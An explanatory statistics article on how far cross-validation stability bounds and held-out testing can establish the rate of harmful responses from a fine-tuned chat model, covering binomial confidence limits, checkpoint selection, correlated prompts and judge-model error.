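# Cross-Validation Stability Bounds and Held-Out Safety Evaluation of Fine-Tuned AI Models

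## What is being estimated, and from which data

Cross-validation estimates how well a statistical model will do on new cases. The analyst trains the model several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and tests each version on the part it missed. The method dates from the 1970s, and theorists have since studied how far its estimates can be from the truth. Much of their work relies on stability, meaning how much the result of training changes when some of the training data are removed.

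Held-out safety evaluation is a newer practice than cross-validation, but it also tests models on unseen cases. A developer gives a fine-tuned language model prompts from outside its training data and counts the harmful responses. Whether the stability bounds for cross-validation limit what such an evaluation can establish, especially when harmful responses are rare, depends on which quantity the developer wants to estimate and where the test prompts come from.

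Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset of 10,000 customer-support exchanges. The developer wants to know how often the fine-tuned model will respond harmfully.

A loss is a number that scores a model on one case. Here a case is a prompt, and the loss is 1 if the model's response is harmful and 0 if it is not. The risk of a model $f$ is its expected loss on a fresh case $Z$ drawn from a stated distribution:

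$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f, Z)].$$

With a loss of 0 or 1, this expectation is a probability, the harmful-output rate, written $p$. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so $p$ averages over possible responses as well as over prompts. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave the same model the same 440 prompts five times, and the scores varied enough to affect how a researcher might interpret them. Another model usually judges which responses are harmful, and it makes mistakes. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions until it answered safety prompts with single meaningless characters, and a widely used safety classifier marked many of those answers as unsafe.

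The simplest way to estimate a risk is with a held-out set: cases that the developer keeps out of training and uses only for measurement. If the developer sets aside 2,000 of the 10,000 exchanges, the model has only 8,000 to learn from, and the estimate rests on only 2,000 cases. k-fold cross-validation gets more out of the same data. The developer splits the $n$ examples into $k$ parts, or folds, $S_1, \dots, S_k$, each of size $m = n/k$, and trains $k$ models. Write $\hat f^{(-j)}$ for the model whose training data omit $S_j$. The k-fold estimate is

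$$\hat R_{\mathrm{CV}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in S_j} \ell\big(\hat f^{(-j)}, z_i\big).$$

The inner average is one model's error rate on the fold left out of its training data, and the outer average is the mean of these error rates over the $k$ models. With $k = 5$, the developer fine-tunes five times, on 8,000 examples each, and each of the 10,000 examples is used for testing exactly once. With $k = n$, known as leave-one-out, each fold is a single example and the developer must fine-tune 10,000 times.

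### Three possible targets

Customers will not normally use any of the five models in that scheme, so the developer could be trying to estimate any of three numbers.

One quantity to estimate is the risk of the fitted model that the developer is about to release, which is how often that model responds harmfully. Its weights are fixed, so how the model would have turned out with other training data is irrelevant.

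Another is the average risk of the training procedure. A training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is the map from a training set and a random seed to a model; the seed settles such things as the order in which training runs through the examples. Run the same procedure on 10,000 other exchanges from the same customers, or on the same exchanges with another seed, and a somewhat different model comes out. The procedure's average risk is the expectation over all of this,

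$$R_n(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(\hat f_n)], \qquad \hat f_n = \mathcal{A}(\text{training set of size } n;\ \text{seed}).$$

This average would matter to a developer who plans to repeat the fine-tuning every month on new exchanges, and to a researcher who claims that a fine-tuning method preserves safety.

The remaining candidate is the risk of a model retrained on all the data after cross-validation. The developer runs the five folds, then fine-tunes a sixth model on all 10,000 examples and releases it. The quantity is again, mathematically, the risk of a single fitted model. But the sixth model has trained on every example, so none is left to test it, and its risk has to be estimated from the scores of the other five models.

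In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) distinguish between evaluating a fitted model, which they call EvaluateModel, and evaluating the procedure that produces it, which they call EvaluateAlg. They say researchers often treat the two as interchangeable. For example, a paper may claim that logistic regression performs well on some problem, which is a claim about a procedure, but support it with a held-out test of one fitted model. Safety researchers can make the same mistake if they conclude from a single run that "fine-tuning on this dataset makes the model less safe". Models produced by the same procedure can differ considerably. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models three times on the same data with different seeds, and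 the share of harmful requests that the models complied with differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26.

Luo and Barber do not rank the two questions. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, suggest that someone who deploys a specific model mostly wants the error of that model, while someone who compares methods may want the average over training sets. By that reading, a developer with a finished chat model wants the risk of that model. But Bates and colleagues show that, for linear regression by least squares, the cross-validation estimate has a lower mean squared error (the average squared distance between an estimate and its target) for the average over training sets than for the error of the fitted model. Theoretical papers also differ in the target they use, and a bound that holds for one target does not automatically hold for another. Abou-Moustafa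 and Szepesvári (2017), in *An a Priori Exponential Tail Bound for k-Folds Cross-Validation*, measure the estimate against the risk of the model trained on all the data, on the ground that the average can differ markedly from the risk on a particular dataset.

Each fold model learns from $n - n/k$ examples, slightly fewer than the model the developer releases. The k-fold estimate is therefore centred on the procedure's average risk at that smaller size, as the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out. With $n = 10{,}000$, that is 8,000 examples for five folds and 9,000 for ten. According to the textbook, cross-validation tends to overstate the error a little because accuracy generally improves with more data. It is doubtful that this holds for harmful output. In the runs of Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, compliance with harmful requests had typically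 risen by about 9 points after 25 of the 200 training steps and by 22 at the end. If more fine-tuning data do more damage, the fold models will look safer than the released model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, however, mostly saw harmfulness rise in the first two passes through the data and fall later, so even the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

### Why stability could matter

A training procedure is stable if a small change in its training data makes only a small difference to the models it produces. Formal definitions of stability differ in what they compare and in whether they take an average or the worst case. For estimating risk, the relevant comparison is between losses, since two fine-tuned chat models may word nearly every answer differently and still have the same harmful-output rate. Stability also depends on how much of the data changes. Removing a whole fold of 2,000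 examples from a set of 10,000 may change the results considerably even if removing one example hardly changes them.

Each fold gives a fair test of the model that omitted it, because that model was not trained on those examples. But the developer will release a different model, retrained on all five folds. The fold scores apply to that model if adding back the missing 2,000 examples barely changes the loss, and a stability coefficient, usually written $\beta$, quantifies this change. The five fold scores are also not independent, because any two of the five models share 6,000 training examples, and every example that tests one model helps to train the other four. Without some limit on how strongly single examples affect the models, it is hard to tell how much averaging the scores improves precision.

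Stability matters for estimating the procedure's average risk because the developer has few models, perhaps only one. One model's risk is a good estimate of the average if other training sets would have led to models with about the same risk. Luo and Barber explain that, under a strong enough stability condition, the question about the procedure is nearly the same as the question about the model, so a held-out set can be used to answer both. Outside that regime, they prove impossibility theorems for tests with limited data.

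Estimating the risk of the fitted model about to be released does not require the fine-tuning procedure to be stable. That model is fixed, so the developer can measure its risk on fresh test cases from the right distribution. The measurement is just as accurate even if another seed would have produced a far more harmful model.

### What a wide bound does and does not imply

Most results in the stability literature are upper bounds, which guarantee that an estimate's error does not exceed a certain figure, either on average or with a stated probability. Suppose cross-validation estimates the harmful-output rate of the developer's model at 0.5%, and a theorem guarantees that the true rate is within 20 percentage points of that estimate. This bound is correct but vacuous, meaning that it is too wide to distinguish a very safe model from a dangerous one. The estimate may still be within 0.1 percentage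 points of the true rate. The width of the bound depends on how much the proof derives from its assumptions, so a sharper proof might narrow it without any change in the data or the model.

This gap between guarantee and performance appears even in very simple cases. In *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026) analysed cross-validation for a rule that ignores everything about a case and predicts whichever of two labels was more common in training. Existing bounds are loose for this rule, and some are vacuous. The paper also shows that a procedure can be unstable, with a risk that shifts by 25 percentage points on average when data are removed, while its cross-validation estimate has no error. Poor stability is therefore a reason to be cautious about an estimate, but it does not prove that the estimate is bad.

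Proving that cross-validation must do badly requires a lower bound, which states that its error is at least a certain size. The same three researchers give one in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) for all procedures that minimise the error on their training data. It shows that when the number of folds is large, cross-validation cannot match the accuracy of a separate validation set as big as the whole dataset, because the folds depend on one another. The bound applies to the least favourable distribution of data, so cross-validation may be more accurate on the developer's own data.

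### Safety prompts come from somewhere else

The discussion so far has assumed, as cross-validation theory does, that test cases resemble training cases. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári, for instance, treat the training examples and the future test case as independent draws from a single unknown distribution. Safety evaluations of fine-tuned models rarely meet this assumption. One of the training sets that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used contains 10,000 science questions with worked answers. They measured accuracy on a test portion of the same data, which fits the theory, but they measured safety on 1,840 prompts from four other collections, including 440 requests across 44 risk categories and 200 unsafe questions from a set designed to catch models that refuse too much. Fraser and colleagues trained on 14,624 general instructions, from which earlier researchers had removed safety-related material,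 and tested on a separate benchmark of harmful requests.

Commercial services make the same division. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to a service that the company is winding down, tells customers to hold out some of their own training data to see whether the model has improved at its task. OpenAI then runs its own checks on the finished model in 13 categories of harm, and blocks deployment if too many examples in a category fail. Microsoft also tests fine-tuned models for harmful responses before it permits deployment.

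The developer in the example has at least two distributions to consider, $P$ for the support exchanges and $Q$ for the safety prompts. Cross-validation on the 10,000 exchanges estimates how often models respond harmfully to support questions, a risk under $P$ that is presumably close to zero, but it does not estimate the risk under $Q$. Average stability under $P$ does not imply stability under $Q$ either, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on prompts very unlike its training data. In one case from Cao and colleagues, a chat model refused to explain how to rob a bank. It began to lay out a plan after brief training on 1,600 general instructions, but still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems, although neither dataset contained anything in favour of robbing banks. If the developer had mixed harmful requests and model refusals into the fine-tuning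 data, the folds would contain such prompts, and cross-validation would also test responses to them.

Prompts in real use follow a third distribution. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, observe that evaluations before release generally use synthetic, handwritten or deliberately difficult prompts, and so poorly predict how often a model will misbehave in service. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a warning about its own figures: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The difference can span orders of magnitude. If the support model complies with 40% of harmful requests, and one customer request in 10,000 is harmful, then compliance with harmful requests accounts for 4 responses in 100,000. Both figures are correct harmful-output rates for the same model, measured over different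 sets of requests. Williams and colleagues get closer to the rate in service by having the new model write the next response to the openings of real conversations. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning can also change with the set of safety prompts used in a benchmark.

One advantage of drawing the safety prompts from a separate source is that the developer can fine-tune on all 10,000 examples and still use every safety prompt to test the exact model it will deploy, provided no earlier stage of training contained those prompts. The developer therefore avoids the choice between training on an example and testing on it, which cross-validation exists to ease.

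## Exact calculation for one finished model

Suppose the developer has finished fine-tuning and has a single model to test. The developer draws $N$ safety prompts at random from the distribution $Q$, collects one response to each, and counts the harmful ones. The model's weights no longer change, and the prompts had no influence on its training. Each response is therefore harmful with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and the count $X$ follows a binomial distribution:

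$$\Pr(X = x) = \binom{N}{x}\, p^x (1-p)^{N-x}.$$

The formula holds even if some prompts are riskier than others, because it only requires that a prompt picked at random leads to harm with probability $p$. For example, one prompt may lead to a harmful response half the time and another never.

This formula does not include the stability coefficient $\beta$, which concerns other models that the training procedure might have produced, or the number of folds $k$, because there are no folds. Nachum and colleagues use a similar case as a baseline for cross-validation, in which a rule returns the same model whatever data it receives. The mean squared error of cross-validation is then $p(1-p)/N$ for every $k$, the same as the error of a held-out set of $N$ cases. Luo and Barber also describe evaluating a fitted model as easy if enough held-out data are available.

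### What 10,000 prompts can establish

The standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed rate $X/N$ and the true rate, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for evaluations scored 0 or 1, with the observed rate in place of the unknown $p$. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the developer uses 10,000 prompts, the standard error is also 1 in 10,000. The chance of seeing no harmful responses is $(1-p)^N = 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. The chance of seeing exactly one is also about 37%.

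A clean result still limits how high the rate can be. The usual exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Its one-sided 95% upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which a count as low as the observed $x$ would have a probability of only 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{N}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{N-i} = 0.05.$$

For $x = 0$ only one term remains, $(1-p_U)^N = 0.05$, and the solution is

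$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. This is the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that never occurred in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. With 10,000 clean prompts the limit is 3 in 10,000. A two-sided interval puts 2.5% in each tail and so has a slightly higher upper limit, 3.7 in 10,000. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the two-sided form. One harmful response in 10,000 would raise the one-sided limit to 4.7 in 10,000.

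The 95% means that, over many evaluations, the upper limit falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time. A clean result on 10,000 prompts is good evidence against a rate of 10 in 10,000, but it cannot distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. The result also applies only to $Q$. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two public benchmark sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries.

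Estimating the rate takes far more prompts than limiting it. If the standard error is to be a fraction $\epsilon$ of $p$, then

$$N = \frac{1-p}{\epsilon^2\, p}.$$

For $p$ = 1 in 10,000 and $\epsilon$ = 0.1, this is 999,900 prompts. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, reach nearly the same figure, about 960,000, for a 95% margin of error of $p/5$. They argue that the margin for a rare event should always be relative to the rate, because a margin of half a percentage point is precise for a rate of 40% but useless for one of 0.01%. The table adds two of Kaur's calculations for clean results.

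| Prompts needed when the true rate is | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of at least one harmful response | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Clean result halves the odds of this rate against half this rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Standard error of a tenth of the rate | 9,900 | 99,900 | 999,900 | 9,999,900 |

The middle row applies to a developer who wonders whether a model's rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000. After 10,000 clean prompts, the odds of the higher rate fall to about 0.61 times their starting value. If the developer started with even odds, the higher rate still has a probability of 38%. One harmful response among the 10,000 would instead have raised the odds by a factor of only 1.2.

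To find out whether fine-tuning has made a model less safe, a developer has to compare two models, which is harder still. Kaur calculates that an evaluation needs 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. For a drop from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the same calculation gives about 370,000 prompts per model.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 attempts by a fine-tuned model at one task. The two-sided exact interval for the failure rate runs from about 3.5 to 15.8 per 100,000, so even after that many attempts, the highest plausible rate is more than four times the lowest. Sampling methods that concentrate on likely failures, such as the one in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), are meant to reduce the number of attempts needed.

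### Where the normal approximation breaks down

Many published error bars come from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. The 95% interval is then the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a developer observes no harmful outputs in a test, the observed rate and the estimated standard error are both zero, so this formula would lead them to report a harmful-output rate of exactly 0%, with no uncertainty.

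Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations and checked how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports larger shortfalls for pass-or-fail data with 15 to 100 cases. Intervals based on the closely related t-distribution contained the true value 84% of the time on average. Wilson intervals, which calculate the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one, contained it 95% of the time.

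Bowyer and colleagues consider the normal approximation adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. That is reasonable for accuracy scores, and their simulations drew true rates uniformly between 0 and 1. It is bad advice for rare harms, because the approximation's accuracy then depends on the expected number of harmful responses, $Np$. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the nominal 95% interval from 10,000 prompts contains it only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of tests find no harmful responses and produce an interval of zero width. McGrath and Burke calculate that coverage falls to 21% with 2,400 prompts. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 5 or 10 expected events, which here means 50,000 to 100,000 prompts.

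The alternatives are easy to compute and nearly agree. For a clean result on 10,000 prompts, the two-sided Wilson interval has an upper limit of 3.8 in 10,000, compared with 3.7 for Clopper–Pearson. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all rates as equally likely gives a one-sided limit of 3.0, the same as the rule of three. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary, but the extra width is tolerable for a safety claim.

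### Choosing the cleanest of 20 checkpoints

Training software usually saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Suppose the developer tests 20 of them on the same 10,000 prompts and releases one that gave no harmful responses. The limit of 3 in 10,000 no longer holds with 95% confidence, because the developer chose the model for its test result. If every checkpoint had a true rate of 3 in 10,000, each would have a 5% chance of giving no harmful responses in the test. If the results were also independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 gave none would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

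A union bound corrects for this. The probability that at least one of $M$ limits is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong. The developer therefore allows each checkpoint an error probability of $0.05/M$ instead of 0.05, and the limit after a clean result becomes

$$p_U \approx \frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{N} = \frac{\ln 400}{10{,}000} \approx \frac{6}{10{,}000}.$$

Choosing among 20 checkpoints thus doubles the limit, and choosing among 400 would triple it. The bound holds no matter how correlated the checkpoints' results are. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to fail on the same prompts, so the true increase is probably smaller. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) derives tighter bounds for such cases.

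The developer could instead choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure it on another. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses such a split to measure how much selection inflates a score, by picking a checkpoint on one half of the test items and comparing its results on the two halves. If the developer splits the 10,000 prompts this way, a clean result on the 5,000 fresh ones gives a limit of 3 in 5,000, which is again 6 in 10,000. Compared with the split, the union bound gives a lower limit for fewer than 20 checkpoints, the same limit for 20, and a higher limit for more.

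The union bound requires the developer to fix the list of candidates before seeing any results. But developers often look at the failures, change the training data and test again on the same prompts. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, the error for $M$ models chosen in advance is of order $\sqrt{\ln M/N}$, but a developer who adapts to earlier results can bias the estimate by as much as $\sqrt{M/N}$. With 20 models and 10,000 prompts, these expressions come to 1.7 and 4.5 percentage points, ignoring constants. Both are far too large to be useful for a rate near 1 in 10,000.

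Another remedy for adaptive reuse is to hide the exact test results. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), the analyst sees only answers with random noise added, so that no single test case can affect them much. This is a form of stability, because the developer's choices then depend little on any one test prompt. The remedy still does not depend on the stability of fine-tuning with respect to its training data.

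### Several responses to the same prompt

One way to obtain 10,000 responses is to take 1,000 prompts and run each ten times. If some prompts are much more likely than others to produce harm, responses to the same prompt tend to agree, and each repeat adds less information than a new prompt would. The intra-prompt correlation $\rho$ measures this agreement. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts, from 0 if all prompts are equally risky to 1 if each prompt always gives the same result. With $r$ responses per prompt, correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by the design effect, a quantity from survey statistics:

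$$D = 1 + (r-1)\rho, \qquad N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{D}.$$

For ten responses per prompt and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5. The 10,000 responses are equivalent to about 1,800 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.3 times what the simple formula gives. More repeats would hardly help. As $r$ grows, the responses to one prompt approach the equivalent of $1/\rho$ independent ones, here 2, so 1,000 prompts can never give the equivalent of more than 2,000. Miller explains this ceiling by splitting the variance into two parts: randomness in the model's answers, which repeated sampling averages out, and variation from the choice of prompts, which it doesn't reduce.

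Prompts written from a common template cause the same problem. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examines mathematics questions, many of which are variants of a shared template. The standard deviation of a 100-question score was 2.7 percentage points when the questions came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled when the calculation accounted for questions that share a passage. Safety benchmarks often contain families of paraphrased requests, so Kaur recommends that developers report the correlation or the effective sample size. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which is defined for whole numbers of independent trials.

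The warning matters in the example. Suppose all 10,000 responses are harmless. Ignoring the correlation gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, and inserting 1,818 into the rule of three gives 16 in 10,000. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own probability of harm, drawn from a beta distribution. With $\rho = 0.5$, its limit is about 10 in 10,000. A developer who does not trust any estimate of $\rho$ can count prompts instead of responses. None of 1,000 independent prompts led to harm in ten attempts, so with 95% confidence fewer than 3 in 1,000 prompts would do so, and the rate per response cannot be higher. This limit of 30 in 10,000 holds for every value of $\rho$, though it is ten times the limit that ignores the correlation.

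Whether repeated responses count as independent depends on what is being estimated. Nazeri and colleagues estimate the probability that a model responds harmfully to one given prompt. For that estimate, repeated responses are independent and the binomial formula is exact. For a fixed list of prompts, the formula can overstate the uncertainty. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a finding from repeated runs on coding problems that the ordinary binomial interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the problems in the benchmark, and about half as wide as it should have been for new problems.

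Published results sometimes lack the detail needed to make any of these corrections. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic chat model. The evaluators sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The card does not include enough information to calculate the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users would experience.

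### Errors by the judge

The formulas so far treat every verdict on a response as correct, but the judge model misses some harmful responses and flags some harmless ones. Let $s$ be its sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it flags, and let $\phi$ be its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses it flags. The rate that the judge reports is, on average,

$$q = s\,p + \phi\,(1-p).$$

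If the true rate of harmful responses is 1 in 10,000 and the judge flags every harmful response but also 0.1% of harmless ones, it flags about 11 in 10,000, of which about ten are false alarms. Adding more prompts makes the estimate of this inflated rate more precise but does not bring it closer to the true rate.

Epidemiologists have had a correction for imperfect diagnostic tests since 1978, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for a failure rate:

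$$\hat p = \frac{\hat q - \hat\phi}{\hat s - \hat\phi}.$$

The developer estimates $s$ and $\phi$ from a calibration set, a collection of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. These estimates have errors of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include them in the variance. With $c_0$ harmless and $c_1$ harmful responses in the calibration set, it is approximately

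$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{N} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{\phi(1-\phi)}{c_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{c_1}}{(s-\phi)^2}.$$

For rare harms, the middle term is the obstacle. Suppose people label as many as 10,000 harmless responses. The judge will flag about 10 of them, give or take 3, and about 11 of the 10,000 test responses, also give or take 3. The developer has to estimate a true rate of 1 in 10,000 from the difference between these counts. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 4.6 in 10,000 and is negative more than a third of the time. Negative estimates also occur with real data. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates were below zero, and one estimate of the judge's error rate rested on three labels. Even with unlimited test prompts, the developer would need about ten million labelled harmless responses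 to reduce the standard error to a tenth of $p$.

Having people check every response that the judge flags takes much less work. In the example, they would read about 11 responses in 10,000, or 1,100 in a million, and throw out the false alarms. Having the judge repeat its verdicts is a poor substitute. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

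Human review of flagged responses does not find the harmful ones the judge missed. If the judge flags nothing in $N$ responses, the rule of three limits $s\,p$, so the limit on the harmful-response rate $p$ is $3/(sN)$. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a judge on conversations with automated transaction agents and measured a sensitivity $s$ of roughly 0.2 to known types of defect. At that sensitivity, a clean result on 10,000 prompts shows only that the rate is below about 15 in 10,000.

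Measuring $s$ requires harmful responses, which a fairly safe model rarely produces. A developer can collect them from less safe models or from deliberate attacks. The calibration and test sets can contain different shares of harmful responses, but the judge must make errors at the same rates in both. Fine-tuning can break that condition because it changes the kind of text the judge assesses. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the safety classifier marked meaningless single-character answers as unsafe, but it might have had a low false-positive rate on the same model before fine-tuning.

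## How the Efron-Stein and Bousquet-Elisseeff bounds work

The binomial formula does not generally apply to cross-validation, because replacing a single example can change many of the scores. If the examples are independent, two inequalities can bound the error of the estimate using the size of these changes. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance, and McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability of a large deviation.

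Suppose the developer cross-validates on $n = 10{,}000$ support exchanges, drawn independently from $P$, and the fine-tuned models respond harmfully to 1 in 10,000 such exchanges.

### The Efron–Stein inequality

Let $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ be the dataset and $F(S)$ any number computed from it, such as a cross-validation estimate. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the same dataset with $z_i$ replaced by a fresh draw. Then

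$$\mathrm{Var}\,F(S) \;\le\; \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(S) - F(S^{(i)})\big)^2\Big].$$

Each term in the sum is the expected squared sensitivity of $F$ to one example. The inequality assumes only that the examples are independent and that $F$ has finite variance. Efron and Stein's 1981 result covered symmetric functions of identically distributed variables, according to the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Efron_Stein_Inequality*, which contains a computer-checked proof of Steele's more general form.

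The proof tracks how the expected value of $F$ changes as the examples become known one at a time. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change when $z_i$ becomes known, after $z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}$. These changes add up to $F - \mathbb{E}F$. Each has mean zero whatever the earlier examples were, so the cross products $\Delta_i\Delta_j$ average to zero and the variance of $F$ is exactly $\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\Delta_i^2]$. Each $\Delta_i$ is the difference between $F$ and its mean over $z_i$, averaged over the examples not yet known. Averaging cannot increase a mean square, so $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i^2]$ is at most the variance of $F$ when only $z_i$ varies, averaged over the other examples. That variance is half the expected squared difference between the values of $F$ at two independent draws of $z_i$, which gives the terms in the formula.

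Another version removes an example instead of replacing it:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,F(S) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[(F(S) - F_i)^2\big],$$

where $F_i$ is any number computed without $z_i$, for instance the same statistic on the remaining $n-1$ examples. The factor of one half is gone because the variance measures squared distance from the mean, and $F_i$ may be further from $F$ than the mean is.

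For a sample mean, the first version is exact. Let $F$ be the average of $n$ independent losses, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Replacing one loss changes $F$ by the difference between the old and new losses divided by $n$, and the expected square of this change is $2p(1-p)/n^2$. Summing over the $n$ losses and halving gives $p(1-p)/n$, the variance of $F$. The removal version, with the mean recomputed on the other examples, gives $p(1-p)/(n-1)$.

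In leave-one-out cross-validation, replacing $z_i$ has two effects. It changes the loss on $z_i$ itself, and it changes the other $n-1$ models, all of which had $z_i$ in their training data. Write $b$ for the root-mean-square change in the estimate that comes through those other models. The inequality then gives

$$\mathrm{SD}\big(\hat R_{\mathrm{loo}}\big) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} + b\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}},$$

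with $p$ the average harmful-output rate of models trained on $n-1$ examples. In the developer's case the first term is 1 in 10,000. The second is no larger than that if $b$ is at most 1.4 in a million. If a replacement either flips one of the other 9,999 verdicts or flips none, it may flip one only once in 5,000 replacements. This is a strict requirement, although models that almost never respond harmfully also have few harmful verdicts to gain or lose. Both terms can shrink as harm becomes rarer.

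A variance bound limits how far the estimate typically strays from its own average, but that average may differ from the risk of the model the developer releases. The bound also controls large errors poorly. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity falls more than 4.5 standard deviations from its mean at most 5% of the time. Even with $b = 0$, that allows an error of 4.5 in 10,000.

### From uniform stability to a bound on risk

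Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, replaced Chebyshev's inequality with one whose error probability falls exponentially. In return, they needed a stricter form of stability. A training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ has uniform stability $\beta$ if, for every training set $S$ of size $n$, every example $i$ and every test case $z$,

$$\big|\ell(\mathcal{A}(S), z) - \ell(\mathcal{A}(S^{\setminus i}), z)\big| \le \beta,$$

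where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without $z_i$. No average appears anywhere in this definition. One freakish training set on which one example matters a great deal is enough to make $\beta$ large, even if such a set would never occur in practice.

McDiarmid's inequality has a matching worst-case condition. If replacing $z_i$ can never change $F$ by more than $c_i$, whatever the other examples are, then

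$$\Pr\big[F - \mathbb{E}F \ge \varepsilon\big] \le \exp\!\left(\frac{-2\varepsilon^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\right).$$

Bousquet and Elisseeff apply this to $F = R(\hat f) - \hat R_{\mathrm{loo}}$, the amount by which leave-one-out underestimates the risk of the model trained on all the data. They need the average of $F$ and its sensitivity to one example.

The bias of the leave-one-out estimate, meaning its average signed difference from the full model's expected loss, is at most $\beta$ in absolute value. This is because each leave-one-out test is an unbiased test of a model trained on $n-1$ examples, and adding the missing example back changes the loss by at most $\beta$.

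Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes any model's loss on any case by at most $2\beta$. The risk $R(\hat f)$ therefore changes by at most $2\beta$. The leave-one-out estimate can change by $2\beta$ plus another $1/n$, because one test case is new and its loss can go from 0 to 1. (Strictly, the leave-one-out part needs the coefficient for $n-1$ examples, which hardly differs.) Adding these bounds gives the sensitivity $c_i = 4\beta + 1/n$.

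Setting McDiarmid's probability equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the theorem. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set,

$$R(\hat f) \;\le\; \hat R_{\mathrm{loo}} + \beta + (4n\beta + 1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

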